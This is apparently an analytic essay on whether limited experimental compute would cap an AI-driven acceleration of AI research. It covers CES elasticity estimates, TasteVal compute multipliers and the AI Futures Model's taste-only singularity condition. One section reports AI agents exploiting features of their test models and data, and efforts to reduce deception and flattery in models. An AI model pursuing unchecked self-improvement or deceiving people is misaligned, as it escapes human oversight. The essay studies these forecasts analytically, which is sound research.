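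Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from thinking. The R² for Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at low effort to 0.49 at maximum effort. By their formula, this raises the expected gain from the model's top choice from 59% to 70% of the gain from the best idea. Ren and colleagues found no consistent benefit. They argue that nobody has a theory of AI training precise enough to support long chains of reasoning, so models that think longer mostly repeat the same intuitions. An agent that worked through every step of a training run in its reasoning would be doing the same calculation as the run, far less efficiently.

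Gathering more information has diminishing returns too. In Foster and colleagues' tests, extending the pilot experiments from five minutes to four hours raised accuracy from 78.5% to 84%. With ten ideas, the added accuracy would save only about half of a full run.

Because of noise, even a predictor that gave each recipe's true average score would often fail to predict the result of a single run. It would still be more useful than running the experiment once, because researchers want to know the true average. But noise makes such a predictor harder to build, since the past results used to train it are noisy too.

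A more lasting problem is that research methods change. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped other models. Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5, which could read the existing recipe, predicted the loss almost exactly without past records. A strong model can therefore correct for some outdated evidence, but it has much less evidence to use when a method is newer than its training data. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, the same training on past ideas as GPT-4.1, GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7%. It is also a weaker model, so its older knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

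A company that relied on predictions would still have to run experiments to keep the predictions up to date. If it ran only the ideas its model rated highly, it would never find out which rejected ideas would have worked, and the model could keep making the same mistake. Running a small random sample of the rejected ideas would reveal such mistakes, but would use some of the compute that the predictions had saved.

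## The argument that research compute sets the pace

Good predictions can spare a company some experiments but not all of them. If its stock of chips is fixed, it may reach a point where extra researchers, human or AI, add almost nothing. Many people who doubt a fast takeoff rely on this argument, which has four premises:

1. Labour and experimental compute are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other.
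2. Useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs.
3. Experiments take time, and running more of them at once doesn't help much.
4. Better choices of experiment can't make up the difference.

If labour and compute are complements, and choosing better experiments can't get more out of the same compute, then compute limits how fast AI can improve its own software. That limit would be tighter if the research needed large, slow experiments.

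### A ceiling on the pace of progress

The precise version of the argument uses a formula from economics with a constant elasticity of substitution, often shortened to CES:

Y = (αC^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, C is experimental compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. α is the weight on compute, and ρ controls how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%.

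When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. If compute is fixed at 1 and L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ), which is 2^(−1/ρ) if the weights are equal. With equal weights, unlimited labour therefore raises the pace at most 5.7 times if ρ = −0.4, and about 87 times if ρ = −0.155.

Both values fall within the range of −1.2 to −0.15 that Davidson gives for other parts of the economy in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table shows the pace of progress with compute fixed and weights equal.

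| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 13 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 43 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | about 87 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the values in the last three columns are close together, so a company whose research sped up two or three times would have learned very little about the maximum possible speed-up.

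A ceiling of 5.7 would still allow a year's progress in about nine weeks. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Once a company reached the ceiling, adding researchers could no longer make up for this, and progress would slow again.

### Better labour or better use of compute

If agents get better at designing experiments, the improvement could count as either more labour or more compute in the formula. Whether the argument works depends largely on which it counts as.

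If an improvement lets the company learn m times as much from each GPU-hour, C becomes mC and the ceiling becomes m times as high. If it only makes labour m times as productive, L becomes mL, which has no effect on the pace once labour is unlimited. For example, with ρ = −0.4 and 1,000 times today's labour, the pace is 4.9. Doubling labour from there raises the pace to 5.0, while doubling what the company learns from each GPU-hour raises it to 9.3.

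Some skills are easy to classify. Writing experiment code faster adds labour, while comparing recipes on shared random seeds, stopping weak runs early and testing many changes in one run all get more out of the same compute. Experimental taste consists of skills like these last three, so Jaffe and Sherburn have good reason to treat it as a multiplier on compute.

However, TasteVal's measurements don't prove that they are right. When labour improves, a team can usually reach the same result with less compute, even if the inputs are complements. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, an agent that was 3.5 times as productive as the expert, but no better at using compute, would need only 1/2.3 as much compute for the same output, which is a compute multiplier of 2.3. TasteVal found the same multiplier for Claude Opus 5.5.

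A higher multiplier would be more informative, because in the formula better labour alone cannot raise the compute multiplier above the ceiling. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7, so a multiplier above that would mean the agent was also using compute better. The best multiplier has recently doubled every three months, so it could pass 5.7 about four months after the 2.3 result. Anyone defending the argument would then have to accept a value of ρ closer to zero, accept that taste multiplies compute, or explain why TasteVal's small tasks are unrepresentative.

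Even a true multiplier on compute may not grow forever, and the theory of active learning suggests limits to its growth where noise dominates. If agents become ten times as efficient and then stop improving, a ceiling of 5.7 rises to 57. AI research would be hugely faster, but progress would still slow down eventually. To keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, agents would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each GPU-hour at least as fast as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

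### The case for complementarity

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives three reasons to think that labour and compute are complements in AI research. One is that, of the software fields it considers, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing by a factor of three to four a year. This suggests that experiments matter a lot, but it can't show whether labour could replace them.

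Evidence from manufacturing also supports this argument. Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that if the same elasticity applied to AI research, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4.

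The third reason is that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries and more recently with language models, and scientific progress hasn't exploded. This shows that research tasks are complements, which is slightly different from showing that compute sets the pace. The argument is also getting old, since it was already circulating in April 2025, before agents did much of the research work at AI companies. Epoch AI itself calls all this evidence low quality.

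### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses can't establish the size of the effect, but the formula has no obvious way to account for better researchers.

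Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because a factory with many new workers at first lacks the machines to use them, but over time its managers find methods that need fewer machines per worker. AI companies might similarly reorganise research around abundant labour. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could do this within days or weeks, though testing a new way of doing research would presumably require experiments too.

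Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Progress then increases both labour and experiments, so the argument's assumption that one of them stays fixed no longer holds.

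Davidson also finds the ceilings themselves implausible. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could optimise every part of its software, stop bad runs early and learn from much smaller experiments. Davidson thinks this would surely speed progress up more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, which requires ρ above about −0.2. This judgement is based on conversations with AI researchers, so it won't persuade someone with a different intuition. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

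Even after these replies, Davidson gave only a 10% to 40% chance that AI companies would get a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year without more hardware. In this view, compute bottlenecks might not matter until late in the process, but they could still stop it.

### The formula treats labour and compute alike

Another objection is that the formula is symmetric between staff and chips. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a company with today's staff and unlimited chips would also progress at most 5.7 times as fast. Anyone who believes chips set the pace would presumably expect a much larger speedup.

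Changing the weights can fix part of the problem. If compute has a weight of two thirds, unlimited labour multiplies the pace by at most 2.8, and unlimited compute multiplies it by at most 15.6. But the ceiling then also depends on the weight, which nobody has measured well.

The formula also can't describe a one-sided bottleneck, because either both inputs can cap progress or neither can. A mediocre team with unlimited compute could test every idea it had, including millions of bad ones, while a brilliant team with no compute couldn't test anything. A large enough number of AI researchers could in principle do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, as Davidson points out, but this would take far more chips than the run itself. The real relationship may therefore be more favourable to compute than any version of the formula with a negative ρ.

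### Four companies and two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by using a lot more compute per employee. The basic equation is

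ln(C/L) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

and its slope is the elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that elasticity, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. The relevant input is now the number of such experiments:

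number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than a company's largest run an experiment can be while still providing what the company needs to learn. If a run a thousandth the size is enough, x is 1,000. Training runs have grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computation itself has become cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

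Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The basic version of the equation uses somewhat better data, but adding the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the basic version were correct.

A weakness in the data affects the second version most. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be little affected. They could be badly wrong if it changed over time, because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant apart from x. The assumption also puts the same training compute data on both sides of the second equation.

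The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data also describe human employees, so they can't show what happens when labour becomes smarter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli lets a related elasticity range from 0 to 0.83 and leaves experimental compute out of the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

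The second version also answers Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute. If a company uses every improvement in its algorithms to build a more capable frontier model, near-frontier experiments become more demanding as fast as the algorithms improve, and the company can't run any more of them. But x can still rise. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from runs a ten-thousandth the size of the largest one instead of a thousandth, the company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, which would raise the ceiling tenfold. The disagreement about complements therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small runs.

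### Discoveries that matter only at scale

Past progress suggests that small runs can miss much of the gain from better algorithms. By an earlier estimate, algorithms for training language models improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this improvement by removing or replacing parts of a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten in total. Adding estimates from other research for the changes they couldn't test still left the total below 100.

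Much of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help more as models get larger. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute used for leading models in 2023 and got a factor of 352.

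The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. OpenAI researchers had published a rule in 2020, based largely on small runs, that put too much of the compute into model size. A 2022 DeepMind paper corrected it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. The two changes together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

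Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may have come from building bigger clusters. The Transformer's advantage kept growing after 2017 because companies kept training larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out, and small training runs might not reveal the next algorithmic change whose advantage grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, though, from models with at most 29 million parameters, and their totals are sensitive to small errors in the trends. They also point out that the LSTM might have performed less poorly with better settings.

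Their method is the best objection to the premise that useful experiments must be large. They found the Transformer's growing advantage by training models at several small sizes and comparing the trends, without any near-frontier runs. A company could test a new design the same way, using more compute than a single small run but far less than a frontier one. But trends from small runs can be wrong, as they were for the 2020 rule on model size and data. Better AI researchers might avoid such mistakes, but they might also need some large runs to check.

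Davidson also objects that progress in algorithms apparently didn't slow over the past decade, even though researchers became able to run far fewer near-frontier experiments. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. This is good evidence against a strict version of the premise, in which those experiments are the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence against the view that progress came from the growing runs themselves, since they would have kept producing gains from the Transformer even with fewer experiments.

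### A method that failed to transfer

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The agents worked only with small models, with 4 billion parameters for the strong one and half a billion for the weak one, so each training run took less than two hours.

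The score is 0 if the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on other kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

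The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, the team tested a different one, which had scored 0.78 in the small models. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have reported a production test of the method that closed 97% of the gap.

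It isn't clear that size caused the failure. The method estimates which of the weak model's labels are wrong, partly from how strongly the larger model prefers one answer to another. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they made the model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The model, dataset and training system also all changed at once. The agents had exploited features of the particular models and data they were given, which can happen at any scale.

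Later results were more encouraging. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful evidence that methods found on small models can work on larger ones, although the difference in size between a small test model and a leading commercial one is presumably much greater.

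Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Claude tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full process, closed 72%.

This result partly supports the premise about scale, because the agents did well when they could experiment on the large model itself. But the winning method needed only about 2,000 training examples, roughly a 15,000th of what Anthropic's normal process uses. Researchers who want to change how an existing model behaves may therefore need access to a large model, but nothing close to a frontier training run for each test. New pretraining designs are harder to test with so little training, because researchers usually have to train a model from scratch.

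### Experiments that have to wait

The formula sets no minimum time for research, so if ρ is zero or higher, enough extra researchers could in theory produce any amount of progress in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard models of research have this flaw because they assume that any number of researchers can usefully work at the same time.

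Adding researchers helps only if they can divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results, because discovering the same algorithm twice is no better than discovering it once. A factory, by contrast, can double its output by doubling its workers and machines, because the second half can do the same thing as the first.

Some of the delay also comes from waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each lasting a week, and researchers can't plan a round until they have seen the results of the previous one. The project takes 20 weeks no matter how many agents work on it. Running more experiments in each round might help a little, but that requires spare chips.

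Trammell calls the tools that let more researchers work at once "parallelization technology". Software for coordinating teams of agents is one example, and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time is another. Three outcomes are possible once AI has automated research:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as the amount of research effort grows, they don't hold progress back.
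- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being developed, progress still accelerates without limit, but more gradually.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which of these describes AI research. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies of the same model can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training. But they also tend to think alike. The nine agents at Anthropic made much more progress when they had different starting points, such as studying the model's internal workings or changing the weight given to different examples. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

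The best answer to the premise about time is that choosing better experiments reduces the number of rounds a project needs. If each round takes a week and a more skilled researcher needs 10 rounds instead of 20, the project finishes in 10 weeks instead of 20. TasteVal's compute multiplier measures this kind of saving. Ending bad runs early and replacing long runs with short ones would also save time. But a project still needs at least one round, and checking that a large model has trained properly will still take as long as training it.

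### Experiments that could settle the question

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have since proposed experiments to resolve the disagreement. They suggested randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how many useful ideas they find. They also wanted tests of whether methods discovered in small runs still work in large ones, and tests that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

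Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of both labour and experimental compute. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents as the labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run, but it probably couldn't measure ρ. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises the pace by 38% if ρ = −0.4, by 40% if ρ = −0.155 and by 41% if ρ = 0. No manager could tell these apart, and it would be hard even in a randomised trial, because luck affects research so much. With 100 times the labour, the pace would be 3.9, 6.7 or 10 times today's for the same values of ρ, and those differences are much easier to detect. A company can't hire 100 times as many researchers for a test, but it can run 100 times as many agents, so a test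 with agents would measure ρ better as well as being cheaper.

Trammell proposes a similar experiment on parallel work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. They could then see how many agents can work on the problem before they start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. If they also varied the number of GPUs, the experiment would show how far agents can make up for a shortage of compute, at least at small scale.

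Researchers have partly carried out some of these ideas. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the benefits of different methods change with model size, but only in very small models. Testing this at frontier scale would require training runs that few organisations can afford.

Epoch AI thinks most software progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms. Early results from small training runs that combined model recipes and datasets from different years support this. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The balance could be different in large models, which can make better use of poor data.

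The randomised trial of labour and compute would give the most direct evidence about the argument. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they hoped AI companies would provide.

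## Experimental efficiency in models of takeoff

Until companies run such a trial, forecasters have to estimate how much AI research would speed up with better experiments and build that into their models. In the most detailed model, the AI Futures Model, research taste largely determines whether progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into this model and a simpler one, a fast takeoff became much more likely in both. But in the AI Futures Model, part of the increase comes from treating compute savings as a gain in every input to research.

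### How the AI Futures Model works

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, eight months after *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress. The model simulates a leading AI company and repeats the following steps:

1. Add up the coding done by people and AI agents. The model then takes roughly the square root of this total, because a hundred programmers working in parallel don't finish a project a hundred times as fast as one.
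2. Combine coding labour with experimental compute to get experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done. This step uses the CES formula with ρ around −0.155. Compute enters it raised to the power 0.65, so doubling the number of chips has less than double the effect.
3. Multiply throughput by research taste to get research effort. The median human researcher has a taste of 1.
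4. Use research effort to improve algorithmic efficiency, S, at the rate S^(1−β) × research effort. The parameter β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.
5. Multiply S by training compute to get effective compute, the model's measure of capability. More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and gives it better taste, and the cycle starts again.

If AI agents increase coding labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, the square root reduces this to a tenfold increase. With equal weights on labour and compute, throughput then rises by a factor of only 2.9. If taste also doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 5.7. Taste has this much influence because it multiplies the result of the formula, so the ceiling that limits labour doesn't apply to it.

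Human taste in the model follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In the December version, someone at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, had a taste of 3.7. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, so each doubling multiplies its taste by a constant factor. AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, and the company's taste is the average across AI and the remaining researchers.

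### When better taste speeds up its own growth

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes an extreme version of this feedback: "With enough research taste, you don't need to do experiments at all". AI with better taste would improve AI faster, which would further improve its taste. If each doubling of taste took less time than the last, the result would be a taste-only singularity, in the AI Futures Model's terminology.

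To find the condition for this, suppose AI has taken over all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and coding no longer improves. Throughput is then constant. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, effective compute rises in step with S, so taste is proportional to S^m. Putting this into step 4 and dividing by S gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

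If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, so progress accelerates. If m is smaller than β, taste improves more slowly than ideas get harder to find, so progress slows down.

Lifland's median parameters in December 2025 were slightly below this line, with m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. With these values, taste doubles once for every four doublings of S, and each doubling of taste takes about 21% longer than the one before. With m = 0.43 and the same β, taste doubles once for every 2.3 doublings of S, and each doubling of taste takes about 17% less time than the one before. In the table, both cases start at the same rate of progress, chosen so that taste first doubles in 12 months in the slower case.

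| Doubling of taste | Months if m = 0.248 | Months if m = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Second | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| Third | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 21.0 | 3.3 |
| Fifth | 25.4 | 2.7 |
| All five | 90 | 21 |

In the faster case, the times shrink so quickly that taste would become infinite after 34 months. The full model caps taste, so the "singularity" is a period of acceleration that ends before taste reaches the cap.

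Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the simulated company keeps buying chips. With Lifland's December parameters, taste alone produced accelerating progress in 38% of simulations. The median simulation took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence is AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually every cognitive task.

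### Where the numbers come from

The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI's taste improves. Before TasteVal, nobody had measured that rate directly, so the developers estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance in other areas. But there is no strong reason to expect taste to improve at the same speed.

The evidence on human taste is also thin. The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, and the survey that supports this had only 12 respondents. Their median answers implied that a standard deviation near the top of the range is worth about as much as one elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01 or 0.95, depending on the assumed number of researchers). Even a much larger survey couldn't show whether the pattern continues beyond the best humans. The model's formula implies that a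 researcher nine standard deviations above the median would be about 45 times as good as the median one, but no such researcher exists to check this against.

Throughput is just as uncertain. The developers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up progress is 2 to 201 times. At the low end, a company would gain little from automating its coding and would depend almost entirely on better taste or more chips.

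*Pseudocode for the model* describes an earlier simulation, from the work on *AI 2027*, that defines taste more concretely. It has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with a running time and an expected gain. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the best gain for the working time it needs. Taste in this simulation therefore multiplies the number of experiments, since a team with a taste of 10 gets about as much from one run as a team with a taste of 1 would get from running ten experiments and keeping the best.

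However, picking from a longer list has diminishing returns. Suppose the gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and one standard deviation multiplies a gain by 2.7. The best of ten experiments is then typically 4.5 times as good as a single random one, the best of 100 is 12 times as good, and the best of 1,000 is 24 times as good. The tenfold increase in taste from 100 to 1,000 therefore only doubles the gain. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold increase in taste always multiplies research effort by ten, which is much more favourable to a fast takeoff.

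### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask more broadly whether AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. That requires a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency to raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. If the rate rises by less than 1%, new improvements shrink relative to the efficiency already reached, and the growth rate falls.

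This total is the sum of two effects. Existing improvements directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with research. If the direct effect of a 1% increase is 0.7%, AI's help must contribute more than 0.3% for the total to exceed 1%.

In the AI Futures Model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the contribution from taste is m. Their sum exceeds 1 when m exceeds β, so the taste-only singularity is a special case of this condition. With Lifland's parameters, the sum is 0.685 + 0.248, or about 0.93. Raising m to 0.43 brings the sum to about 1.12.

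To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the speedups AI engineers report that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

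The gap is larger than it may look because the effect compounds. Leading models gain about 15 ECI points a year. To meet the condition, research productivity would have to rise about tenfold over those 15 points, but the estimate implies a rise of about fourfold.

The 9% figure is a rough calculation from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which could easily be wrong. It also seems to be rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But even if the condition is met, the acceleration might not last, because a shortage of experimental compute, data or human labour could later weaken the feedback. They also think that limits on power and capital could slow the growth of compute, and that regulation could delay the use of better AI.

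### Adding TasteVal's trend

To use their results in takeoff models, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI model's compute multiplier with its ECI score. The multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points (interval 3.1 to 8.8) since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before that.

They then ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters, under which taste doubles about every 8 points, and compared the results with those from TasteVal's faster rate.

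| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The change from 8 points to 4.6 makes m about 1.7 times as large. Many simulations had been only slightly below the line, so a moderate increase in m pushed them over it. (The value of 0.43 in the earlier example is Lifland's m raised by the same proportion.)

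The interval around 4.6 extends to 8.8 points, which is slower than the rate Kokotajlo had already assumed, so the data are compatible with no change in the forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

The two projects are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead supported TasteVal's design. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which describes the August version of the AI Futures Model, early TasteVal results had already led Lifland to assume that AI's taste improves faster and influenced Halstead's estimates. Kokotajlo's rate was already higher than theirs and did not change, so the comparison in the table does not count the same evidence twice.

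In the model from Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI helps research by getting more work out of inference compute. Jaffe and Sherburn added a separate benefit, that AI with better experimental taste gets more out of experimental compute. A doubling of experimental efficiency every 4.6 points is equivalent to about 16% more experimental compute per point. How much this contributes to research depends on the share of the research budget that goes to experiments that AI directs.

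If AI directs all experiments and the company spends nothing on human researchers, this addition is enough to sustain acceleration when the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21, almost regardless of how the company divides its spending between experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3, so acceleration sustains itself over most of the plausible range.

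If a third of the budget still goes to people, only the upper half of that range is enough, and none of it is once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Today's companies are probably closer to this case, since they still employ many researchers and use much of their compute for experiments. The calculation also assumes that the original estimate of AI's effect on research doesn't already include better experiments. If engineers report being faster partly because AI suggests better experiments, adding TasteVal's trend counts the same gain twice.

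### Does a compute multiplier act like taste?

TasteVal measures a multiplier on experimental compute, but taste in the AI Futures Model multiplies throughput as a whole, including the contribution from coding labour. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into the model without converting between the two, even though doubling the chips available for experiments has a much smaller effect in the model than doubling taste.

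The table shows how much less, using the December parameters and equal weights on labour and compute. The last column shows how many ECI points would be needed to double research effort if the compute multiplier doubled every 4.6 points.

| Change | Research effort | ECI points to double research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Taste doubles | × 2 | 4.6 |
| Experimental compute doubles, unlimited coding labour | × 1.57 | 7.1 |
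| Experimental compute doubles, 100 times today's coding labour | × 1.30 | 12 |
| Experimental compute doubles, today's coding labour | × 1.25 | 14 |

If better experiments act like extra chips, research effort doubles every 7.1 points at best, only a little faster than the 8 points Kokotajlo assumed. Most of the rise in the chance of a taste-only singularity, from 51% to 88%, would then presumably disappear. If coding labour is limited, the chance could even fall below 51%.

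However, there is a good argument for using the rate directly. TasteVal's multiplier measures serial compute, so a company whose whole research programme had a multiplier of 2 would progress twice as fast. Doubling taste has the same effect in the model, whereas doubling the chips mostly adds parallel experiments.

The right conversion depends on how the agent saves compute. Suppose an expert needs 20 rounds of experiments and tests four recipes in each round. One agent needs only 10 rounds of four recipes, and another needs 20 rounds of two. On a single GPU, both agents finish in half the expert's time and get a multiplier of 2. At a company that can test all four recipes at once, the first agent still finishes in half the time, but the second takes as long as the expert, though it leaves half the chips free for other projects.

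TasteVal can't distinguish these two kinds of saving, so the correct rate could be anywhere between the direct conversion and the much slower one. Repeating the test with eight GPUs per Researcher would help separate them, because an agent that saved only on recipes would lose most of its lead in elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the one for serial compute, which would make their estimate too conservative, but nobody has measured whether it is.

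The forecast uses only the multiplier's growth rate, not its current level. If Opus 5.5's lead of 2.3 over the best expert carried over to company research, AI would already have matched the top human researcher's taste, a milestone that the AI Futures Model places after full coding automation. Companies still rely on people to set research priorities, so the level doesn't seem to carry over, at least for taste as a whole. The growth rate might still carry over, but this makes that less safe to assume.

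### Will the trend continue?

The forecast also assumes that the compute multiplier keeps doubling every 4.6 ECI points until superintelligence arrives. So far, the fast trend covers only about three doublings, from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5.

If ECI scores kept rising by 15 points a year, the multiplier would double about seven more times by late 2028. AI would then be nearly 300 times as efficient as the best expert, and would need about eight minutes of GPU time to match what the expert does with 40 GPU-hours. On many problems, that may be too short for even one training run. An agent could be this efficient only if it could already predict most results, or learn what it needed from much smaller runs. Progress on tests of prediction has been slow, and the theory of active learning suggests that savings stop growing where noise dominates.

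Diminishing returns near the end of the 40 hours may also explain part of the fast doubling. If so, the multiplier would grow more slowly for companies that usually stop earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn add that the trend could slow if further gains require new ideas.

### Does the choice of problems improve as fast?

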